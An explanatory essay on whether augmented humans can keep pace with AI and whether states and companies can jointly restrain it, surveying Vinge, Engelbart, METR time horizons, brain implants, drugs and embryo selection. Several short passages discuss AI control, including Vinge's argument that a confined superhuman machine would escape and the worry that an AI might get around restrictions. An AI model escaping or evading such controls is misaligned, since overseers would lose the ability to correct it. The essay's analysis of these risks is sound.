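# Can augmented humans keep pace with AI, and will humanity fail to control AI collectively?

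## The two claims and where they come from

Intelligence augmentation means increasing what a person can think through or get done, by changing the brain or giving it tools. Writing and the slide rule are old examples. Modern proposals include drugs, genetic selection, brain implants and AI assistants. Some technologists worry that AI will become so much better than people at intellectual work that people lose any real say in what happens, and they see augmentation as an answer. Others expect people to lose that say because governments and companies compete, and in their view competitors have a poor record of jointly leaving a dangerous technology alone.

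People often state both claims so loosely that no evidence could count against them. A testable version of the augmentation claim is that, as AI grows more capable, people who enhance their own intellect will still contribute something the best AI alone lacks, and will still be able to understand and overrule what it does. Evidence would count against this if, across many fields, people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone, or if people routinely approved work whose faults they could not find. The claim must also specify a level of AI. It is fairly easy to accept for the systems of 2026 and much harder to accept for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

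Collective restraint means that several actors hold back from a technology because they agree that it is dangerous. The coordination claim is that the states and companies able to build dangerous AI will not do this firmly enough to keep it under human control, even if most of them come to believe in the danger. Strong evidence against this claim would be an agreement that covered everyone near the frontier, let the parties check on each other, and survived a period when cheating was advantageous. The absence of disaster would not be strong evidence, since AI might turn out to be easy to control without any restraint. Some people hold that humans *cannot* restrain themselves here, and others hold only that they probably won't. A list of past failures supports the weaker version much better than the stronger one.

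### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, put both ideas into one short essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that technology would soon produce minds more intelligent than human ones, and that those minds would build still better ones on ever shorter timescales. He called this the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. Computers might reach superhuman intelligence by themselves, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces might join a person to a machine so closely that the user counts as superhuman, or biology might improve the brain directly. All but the biological route depended on better hardware. Based on hardware's steady improvement, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because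 Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

Vinge thought competition would keep anyone from stopping it. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, he argued, the economic and military advantage of each advance is so great that forbidding such things "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued against two possible safeguards. The first, suggested by the engineer Eric Drexler, was to confine a superhuman machine and examine its results from outside. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, that person would find a way to escape. The second safeguard was to build rules into the machine. Vinge thought any rules strict enough to work would leave it clearly less able than machines without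 them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind.

Much of this is assertion. Vinge examined no actual ban, successful or failed. He also moved quickly from "the advantage is large" to "somebody will always take it", but whether the second follows from the first depends on what the competitors know about each other and how much they fear the outcome.

The augmentation claim comes later in the essay, under the name Intelligence Amplification. Vinge thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman minds than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on them ought to be easier than working out what we are and then building machines that are all of that. The second half of that argument has held up poorly, because engineers built the AI systems of the 2020s by training them on enormous amounts of data, without first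 having to work out what a human being is.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be the safer route, but he admitted that he could not show it. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite" and that millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind designed from scratch might be more benign.

He tied the two claims together in a conference talk twelve years later. Vinge (2005) called banning research futile and partly for that reason recommended amplification, which might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. He hoped this would leave room for some thought and some control during those events, though he did not expect it to slow them down. He also accepted an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who feared enhanced humans more than machines because humans inherit aggression. In response,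 Vinge proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

### Older roots

Vinge was drawing on ideas that go back to the 1950s. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many candidates. Machines can amplify physical power, and Ashby saw no reason in principle why they could not also amplify the power of selection, and so intelligence. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the questions and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He expected machines to outdo the brain at most of its functions eventually, and meant the partnership for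 the interim, which he guessed might last fifteen years, or ten, or five hundred. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, set out a research programme that included the idea that better tools help people to build better tools.

The rival view comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper Vinge quoted at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought someone would probably build one before 2000, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about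 Vinge's dates too.

### The routes of augmentation

The proposals differ in what they change and in how long they take to work.

- Drugs and electrical or magnetic stimulation act on the brain that a person already has. Vinge did not discuss them.
- Genetic methods act on the next generation. The nearest to practice is embryo selection, which means choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation by a genetic score that predicts a trait.
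- Implants connect the brain to a computer. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that tapping the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision. Adding a wholly new high-bandwidth path looked so hard to him that he suggested installing it while the brain was still forming, and trying this on animal embryos first.
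- External tools leave the brain alone. Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test of 1993. He proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments, and wanted decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it.
- Better-organised groups pool what their members know. Vinge imagined new rules of order for networked teams, and he considered the internet the fastest-moving project on his whole list.

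AI assistants belong with the external tools, but unlike a drug or a gene, they improve whenever AI improves. A person who relies on them therefore gains from the progress he is trying to keep up with.

### What keeping pace could mean

In the most demanding sense, keeping pace means that an augmented person working alone does as much as the best AI, and does it as well. Matching the volume is already out of reach at the companies that build AI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's internal figures, gives 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. But hours of machine work are a poor guide to its value, and falling behind on volume may not matter much, just as people can run an accounting firm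 without matching a calculator at arithmetic.

In a weaker sense, people keep pace if they add something, so that a human-AI team does better than the AI alone. The evidence from late 2026 still favours people by this standard. According to the same report, OpenAI's specialists credited humans with most of the key ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones. They also thought they were better than AI at picking promising research directions, though one doubted that this would last long. Because these specialists were rating their own usefulness, an outside check is helpful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology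 Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. That account is second-hand, and METR's own grading may have been less absolute.

Keeping pace can also mean being able to judge what an AI does and overrule it. This takes enough understanding to notice that the AI is wrong and enough practical power to stop it. A person can easily have only one of these. A manager, for example, may have access to the off switch but no idea whether the code is sound. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Human researchers remained in control of the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That finding concerns who directs the work, not how much of the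 AI's output anyone could check line by line.

The abilities that matter for controlling AI are contributing and overruling. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone might keep supplying useful ideas to a system long after losing the ability to check it.

### The speed to be matched

The best-known measure of how fast AI is moving is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the average time of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

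P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks the results, explains that a two-hour horizon does not measure how long an AI runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is like a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with success criteria that a computer can check.

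METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and got 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found 4.2 months using METR's stricter 80% horizon, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), gave roughly four months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems, found 4.8 months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

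The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their current level. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, has a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML and about 12 hours on METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the METR figure, and Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take that figure literally. METR has too few long tasks to measure the horizon precisely. In January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

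Outside analysts have also checked the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early doublings therefore required less improvement in AI ability than the recent ones above half an hour.

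On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A more basic criticism is that tidy benchmark tasks exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures from inside the AI companies to calculate the length of real tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, he gets only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

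The gap in level is hard to dismiss. The slow growth is less certain because, as OpenAI itself warns, researchers may hand over harder work as their agents improve. OpenAI's numbers also look less modest at lower success rates. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the 50% horizon on real research work was probably around two hours, well below the benchmark figures but rising quickly.

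The pace may be increasing. In its investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that by October 2026 AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement, because Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain.

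## Arguments about whether augmented people could keep up

If a drug or a new method doubles someone's productivity, they gain on AI once, then start to fall behind again as the AI keeps improving. People who think augmentation could work therefore need a reason to expect repeated gains, or to think that humans don't need to match AI.

### Tools that help build better tools

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, looked to tools for repeated gains. He thought of a working person as one part of a system that also includes physical tools, language (both words and the concepts a person thinks with), working methods, and training in how to use them all. People solve complex problems by breaking them into steps small enough for a human mind, and the rest of the system helps them do that. Engelbart concluded that people could become far more effective with the brains they already had.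 He wrote that what a given person achieved in 1962 had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited".

Engelbart's strategy was to take the quickest gains first and use the added ability to win the next ones. He wanted the first prototype to help computer programmers, who could then write a better version. He expected each improvement to set off others, and compared the possible total gain to the progress in personal travel since horses and sailing boats. He later called this "bootstrapping" and stressed that skills and procedures had to develop along with the machines.

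In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson asked why using tools to improve other tools had never made any one team unstoppable. The debate is collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries.

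Hanson considered Engelbart the closest real case. Engelbart understood very early that computers suited this kind of loop and led a skilled team for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference.

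Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools were limited because they helped with only the visible part of the work. Suppose Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter. A word processor that he expected to give a 20% gain would then give only 2%, because finding good arguments still happens in the brain, where the software can't help. A 50% gain in productivity might lead to another 10%, then another 1%, and then stop, for a total increase to about 1.7 times the original productivity.

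Both explanations fit the one case, so it doesn't show which is right. Hanson also asked a slightly different question from the one that matters here. He asked whether one group could pull away from other people, and part of his answer was that good ideas leak. Leaks would shrink UberTool's lead by helping everyone else improve. The mouse and hypertext spread across the world, and engineers have used computers to design better computers ever since, so in that sense Engelbart's loop did run, at the speed of the whole economy.

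AI tools could make Engelbart's loop run faster because, unlike a word processor, they do some of the user's thinking. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes programming teams that reportedly use AI agents to "enter takeoff", with productivity rising every week. These reports of the teams' experience don't show how long such growth lasts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, expects the returns to AI's share of AI research to compound while the returns to the human share diminish, so that people become less and less involved. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark sees this work from the inside, but his company also benefits when people believe in rapid progress. If he is right, the loop will continue, but humans will contribute a shrinking part of it.

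### Merging with the machine

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are the best-known advocates of connecting the brain to a computer. They think people already have powerful machines but exchange information with them too slowly.

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy argues in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222* that brains have to be connected to silicon, because silicon chips improve exponentially and brains don't. He infers from Kurzweil's work that whatever people connect to silicon starts to improve exponentially too. The speed of the connection then determines how much of the machine's power a person can use. Speech and typing send one word at a time, and McConaghy says he thinks much faster than he can talk.

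McConaghy also wants a fast connection so that people can control the machine. AI companies shape their models partly by training them on people's ratings of their answers. He imagines a similar process running continuously between each person and a machine connected to their brain. If the connection were slow, the machine would do most of its work before its owner could react.

McConaghy expected superintelligence within three to ten years, so he wanted brain-computer interfaces to reach at least millions of people quickly. One route to that scale starts with implants for patients, and another with headsets people would buy for convenience, such as glasses for sending silent messages. The second route moves to implants once users want more speed. Jim Rutt, the host, doubted that anyone would wear a device on their face to send slow texts. McConaghy agreed that such a product would have to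 be five or ten times better than a phone in some important respect.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that screens already put information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing words. Keyboards and mice are also hard to beat for getting information out. To improve on reading, they argue, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are a long way from knowing how the brain stores those. If scientists began to work this out, AI researchers might be the first to use the partial results.

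Carl Shulman, who has written about AI and brain emulation, thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought (*Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, 2023). As a made-up example, suppose a researcher spends a fifth of the day exchanging information with a computer and the rest thinking. An implant that made the exchange instant would save that fifth, so the researcher would work 1.25 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from speeding up the thinking or moving it into the machine. The next section covers the speeds that implants have reached.

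As for control, Shulman argues that an AI that is trying to help would understand from ordinary speech what people want, and that an AI people don't trust especially shouldn't be able to read and write to their brains. He leaves out the case in between, where a helpful AI makes too many decisions for its owner to say in advance what they want in each one. A faster link might help a little, but the owner would still have to think about every decision.

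### People with tools as the right comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people need to match AI at all. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but remained technologies that people used, and they object to treating it as a separate species. They argue that technology has made humans enormously more powerful over thousands of years, while human brains have changed little. AI acting alone should therefore be compared with people who have AI, not with unaided people.

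Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that control requires equal intelligence, just as a crane operator doesn't need to be as strong as the crane. They argue that people could manage capable AI through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and systems that shut down safely when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to be directing and supervising AI.

They also think people will have time to adjust. In slides on the paper, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products companies build with it, and both from the slower process of people adopting those products and reorganising their work. If he is right, a time horizon that doubles every four months is weak evidence of how fast the rest of society has to move.

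*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first. But it argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, and that seeing AI as a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs is "deeply wrong".

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that control doesn't require equal intelligence. Politicians direct scientists whose work they couldn't do. But this works partly because other scientists can check the advice and because the advisers have careers to lose. Supervising AI is similar only if checking its work is much easier than doing it, and if the restrictions hold against a system that, unlike a crane, may find ways around them. Supervisors who need other AI systems to do the checking also need reasons to trust those systems.

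The historical argument also has little bearing on tools that can operate themselves. Earlier tools mostly needed someone to operate them, so a person with the tool was bound to beat the tool alone. Slow adoption is also less reassuring because AI companies are the ones whose work speeds up AI, and researchers at OpenAI have taken up agents quickly.

### The 747 and the cyborg horse

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compared augmenting people to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and building AI to building the 747 from scratch. He thought building AI would be hard, but easier than augmenting people, and that people could then use the AI to augment themselves.

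Yudkowsky worked this through for an extreme case, in which scientists scan a brain neuron by neuron, run it on a computer and then improve it. The simulation has to copy every biological quirk that affects thinking, so it needs far more computing power than the brain has. Researchers who could scan a brain that well would have had detailed pictures of its circuits for years. To make the copy smarter, they would also need to know what its parts do and how they contribute to intelligence. He argued that by then somebody would have had more than enough hardware and theory to build an AI. He also worried about whether the improved copy would stay sane, because the brain copes badly with changes to its design.

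He thought smaller improvements were not worth waiting for. A drug that makes a researcher somewhat sharper doesn't produce a mind beyond Einstein's, so it might be better to find an exceptionally able person to work on the problem. He expected regulators to refuse human experiments and noted that even geniuses take years to learn their field.

Yudkowsky said he wasn't strongly confident in any of this, and he offered to change jobs if someone found an augmentation method that was easier, safer and powerful enough. So far AI has come first, as he expected. Like Vinge, though, he seems to have overestimated how much its builders would first have to understand about intelligence. AI was easier to build than he thought, but that didn't make it easier to augment humans.

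If Anyone Builds It gives a later version of the analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that augmented humans could not compete with a superintelligence, just as cyborg horses built with 1908 technology could not have competed with the Model T. They accept that a horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but say a cyborg horse is so much harder to make than a car that even a project begun twenty years before the first mass-market car would have finished too late. They still want humanity to augment people, because smarter people might help find a way out of the danger.

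Both analogies compare the human to the animal. That comparison fits drugs, genes and implants, which change the body, much better than it fits tools. People flew by building aeroplanes and getting in, without having to enlarge a bird. When the Model T replaced the horse, riders learned to drive. Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same examples to support their own case. The horse analogy would apply to people who use tools only if the car drove better without a driver.

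### How long an advantage would last

Shulman's argument applies to the driver too. He was replying to *We have to Upgrade*, a March 2023 post which argued that people had no good future unless they became superintelligent themselves. Its guess was that this would take about 15 years and that people would lose control of AI in about 6. Some readers thought even 15 years was too optimistic, including one who had left a neuroscience PhD after coming to think that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away.

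Shulman thought that the available enhancements would achieve little before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). After that, he wrote, they would not let people keep up for "more than a few weeks or months", because research would rapidly improve the machine half of any human-machine pair while the brain stayed much the same. Nearly all of the pair's ability would soon be in the machine, and the cyborg would in effect be an AI system. Any benefit from enhancement would therefore have to come early, from helping people make better decisions about the first AGI.

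Shulman made a partial exception for brain emulation, which means running a human mind on a computer. People could speed up an emulated mind, copy it and gradually improve it, so biology would no longer limit it. But he expected partial knowledge of the brain to lead to AI before it let anyone emulate a particular person. He thought emulation was something to attempt with the help of early AGI.

The comment contains no calculation, but a simple one shows what his estimate requires. Suppose a person and an AI start level, the AI's capability doubles every D months, and an augmentation multiplies the person's productivity once by G. The person then stays ahead for

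T = D × log₂(G) months.

| One-off gain in human productivity | AI doubles every 7 months | AI doubles every 4 months | AI doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 4 weeks | about 2½ weeks | about 4 days |
| Twofold | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Tenfold | 23 months | 13 months | 3.3 months |
| Hundredfold | 47 months | 27 months | 6.6 months |

At a doubling time of four months, making a person twice as productive delays the point when AI catches up by four months, and making them ten times as productive delays it by about thirteen. Yudkowsky's series of diminishing improvements, worth 1.7-fold in total, would delay it by about three months. Shulman's "few weeks" corresponds to a gain of 10% or so at this pace. Shulman also expected AI research to speed up, and if AI started doubling every month, even a larger gain would run out within weeks or a few months. His estimate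 is therefore reasonable for weak enhancement or very fast progress, but too pessimistic for a tenfold gain at the current rate. Even a tenfold gain is only a delay, and to keep pace permanently, people would need an augmentation that itself keeps doubling every four months.

The calculation simplifies by putting people and AI on a single scale, although AI is far ahead at some work and behind at other work. It also treats capability as productivity, but the four-month figure comes from time horizons, and an AI that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful. The doubling time could get shorter or longer. The calculation also leaves out tools that improve along with AI. They are the only augmentation with any prospect of growing fast enough, but the improvement is in the machine rather than the person, which was Shulman's point.

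### Cyborg periods

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 essay by the ACS research group, divides the history of each field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and a team of both beats either alone. In the AI period, AI does about as well alone, and the human contribution is negligible or harmful. At the time, the group placed high-level organisational decisions in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in the AI period. Some fields may skip the cyborg period, and others may stay in it indefinitely.

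A comment on the essay proposes distinguishing the human, cyborg and AI periods by the best way to spend a $1,000 project budget. In the human period, it is best to spend all of it on people. In the cyborg period, it is best to spend some on each, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, spending even one dollar on a human instead of AI makes the result worse.

The commenter argues that adding a person can make a team worse, even though the person could simply accept whatever the AI suggests, because people don't know when to do this. Suppose a person's judgement is better than the AI's in one decision out of a thousand. If the person overrules the AI ten times and is right once, the team gets one better decision and nine worse ones. To help the team, the person would need to recognise the rare case, which may be as hard as the original problem.

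Chess is the usual example of a field that has passed through all the stages, but one reader questioned whether it has. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult engines, and some people claimed that these players still did better than engines alone. Another commenter replied that the claim rested on old or weak evidence, including a 2016 interview. He guessed that money spent on more hardware would now help a team more than its human player does. Draws have also become so common that there is little room to improve results. His guess would put chess in the AI period by the budget test, but the commenters had no direct trial to confirm it.

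A cyborg period ends if AI becomes good at everything the person used to supply. It can also end earlier, because the person is slow. Suppose a task takes someone ten hours, people must do a tenth of it themselves, and an AI does the rest 50 times faster. The person's part takes one hour and the AI's part takes about 11 minutes, so the team finishes in 71 minutes, or 8.5 times as fast. In general, if h is the share that people must do and the AI is a times as fast as a person on the rest, then

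speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With h at one tenth, a faster AI alone can never raise the speed-up above tenfold. Making the AI ten times faster again raises the speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.8, while making the person twice as fast instead raises it to 14.7. This is a good argument for augmentation, since a team held up by its human member gains most when that member improves.

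If AI can take over most of the person's part and leave them only a hundredth of the task, the team works about 34 times as fast as the person alone. If the AI does the whole task, it works 50 times as fast. An employer who cares about speed may therefore remove the person entirely, even if their contribution still improved the result a little.

The example assumes that the human share is fixed and that the AI's work needs no correction. In practice the share may grow, because someone has to check more output and fix mistakes. A person could start the next task while the AI is busy, but each task would still need an hour of human time, so one person could finish at most ten tasks in the ten hours that one task used to take. The formula also measures only speed. A hospital might accept a slower diagnosis if a doctor's review made it more accurate.

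The human tenth might consist of checking the AI's work and deciding whether to go ahead. If so, cutting it would make the team faster but also remove the person's ability to overrule the AI. The budget test handles this case badly, as its author admitted. He thought that people who tell a well-behaved AI what they want would remain a valuable part of the system even in the AI period, and he wasn't sure which period such a system belonged to.

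The ACS group expects many of the most important decisions about deploying AI to come during cyborg periods, when people have more power than before and AI doesn't yet dominate. It also thinks the order in which AI advances in different fields matters. If AI gets good at helping people reach agreements before it automates AI research, people might use it to negotiate limits on more powerful systems. If it automates AI research first, they may have much less time to do so.

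## What genes, drugs and brain implants have been measured to do

The larger the gain from an augmentation, the longer people could keep pace with a fast-improving AI. Researchers have measured gains from drugs, genes and implants, mostly on short laboratory tests and hardly ever on real research. They often report a standardised difference, d, which is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so d = 0.2 corresponds to 3 points. The conversion to IQ points is only a rough guide to the size of a gain, because someone who does slightly better on a memory test hasn't necessarily become more intelligent.

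### Drugs and brain stimulation

School is a good benchmark for anything meant to make people cleverer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They chose studies designed to separate the effect of school from the tendency of brighter pupils to stay longer, for example by comparing pupils from before and after a government raised the leaving age. An extra year of education added roughly 1 to 5 IQ points, and the gain seemed to last into old age.

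The usual "smart drugs" are methylphenidate, prescribed for attention disorders under names such as Ritalin, and modafinil, prescribed for narcolepsy. Carl Roberts and colleagues, in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), pooled placebo-controlled trials in which people took the tests while the drug was active. They found an average effect of d = 0.21 for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, or about 3 and 2 points on the IQ scale. Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention, where d was slightly above 0.4. At best, a dose improves scores about as much as a year of school does, and the effect wears off the same day.

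A 2015 review, *Pills or Push-Ups?*, cites a much larger effect for methylphenidate, d = 1.4, from work by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues. That would be 21 IQ points if it held for general intelligence. But according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, Repantis's meta-analysis found some effect on memory and no significant improvement in attention or executive function (planning and self-control). Another review, *The impact of neuroscience on society*, found that the benefit for learning appears mainly when people have to recall or recognise something after a delay. The drug may therefore help people store what they have learned without helping them think. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

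According to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, modafinil improves vigilance, memory and executive function much more in sleep-deprived people than in rested people, and repeated doses don't stop performance from declining as sleep loss continues. The evidence for rested people conflicts. One meta-analysis found gains in working memory and planning, while a more recent review concluded that there was no cognitive benefit.

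Two experiments tested something closer to the thinking that research requires. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 people to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. There were too many combinations to try them all. Each person did the task on methylphenidate, modafinil, dexamphetamine and a placebo, on different days. On the drugs, people worked harder and made more moves but found worse solutions, and those who had done best on the placebo tended to fall below average.

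Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017) had 39 tournament chess players play about 3,000 timed games against a computer. Neither drug improved the overall results, because players taking them thought longer and lost more games on time. After the researchers corrected for this, both drugs seemed to help. A scientist who isn't under time pressure might get some of that benefit, but the knapsack results suggest that extra effort can also go into worse ideas.

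Transcranial stimulation sends weak currents or magnetic pulses through the scalp. Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter (2015) pooled studies in which healthy people received a single session of direct current, and found no reliable effect on any mental ability. Alternating current, which experimenters can tune to the brain's own rhythms, has had better results. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023) combined 102 studies with more than 2,800 participants and found modest to moderate improvements. But the participants included older people and psychiatric patients, and doing better on a laboratory task soon after a session is weak evidence that someone would do better over a year of work.

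No trial has shown that a drug or a current makes researchers even 10% more productive, a gain that AI would overtake within weeks.

### Choosing among embryos

Differences in IQ are partly genetic, and the genetic part comes from thousands of DNA variants, each with a tiny effect. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of schooling. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries, each weighted by its estimated effect. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate the score.

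Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain from taking the embryo with the highest score is

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2) IQ points.

R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts through direct genetic effects (the effects of the child's own genes). If R² is 0.05, the predictions for unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. Embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. Each inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, and this reshuffling produces about half of the genetic variance in the population. The formula therefore divides R² by two, which reduces the standard deviation to about 2.4 points.

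The other term, i(n), is how far the best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 2.4, or about 3.7 points.

| Embryos to choose from | i(n) | Gain at R² = 0.05 | Gain at R² = 0.15 | Gain at R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
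| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 18.8 |

Choosing from ten times as many embryos raises the gain from selection by about 60%, while a tenfold increase in R², the share of variation in a trait that a genetic score predicts, more than triples it. The prospects for embryo selection therefore depend mostly on how accurate the scores become.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated gains of 4.2, 11.5 and 18.8 IQ points for choosing the best of 2, 10 and 100 embryos. These gains, shown in the last column, would require scores that captured most of the genetic influence on IQ, which no score did then or does now.

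In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos using the polygenic scores of the time could add about 2.5 IQ points, or about 2.5 centimetres if parents selected for height. They also studied large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height wasn't the tallest.

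The effect on any one child's IQ would be just as uncertain. Siblings' IQs vary around the family average with a standard deviation of 10 or 11 points. If selection adds 3.7 points on average, the chosen child still has roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring below the family average.

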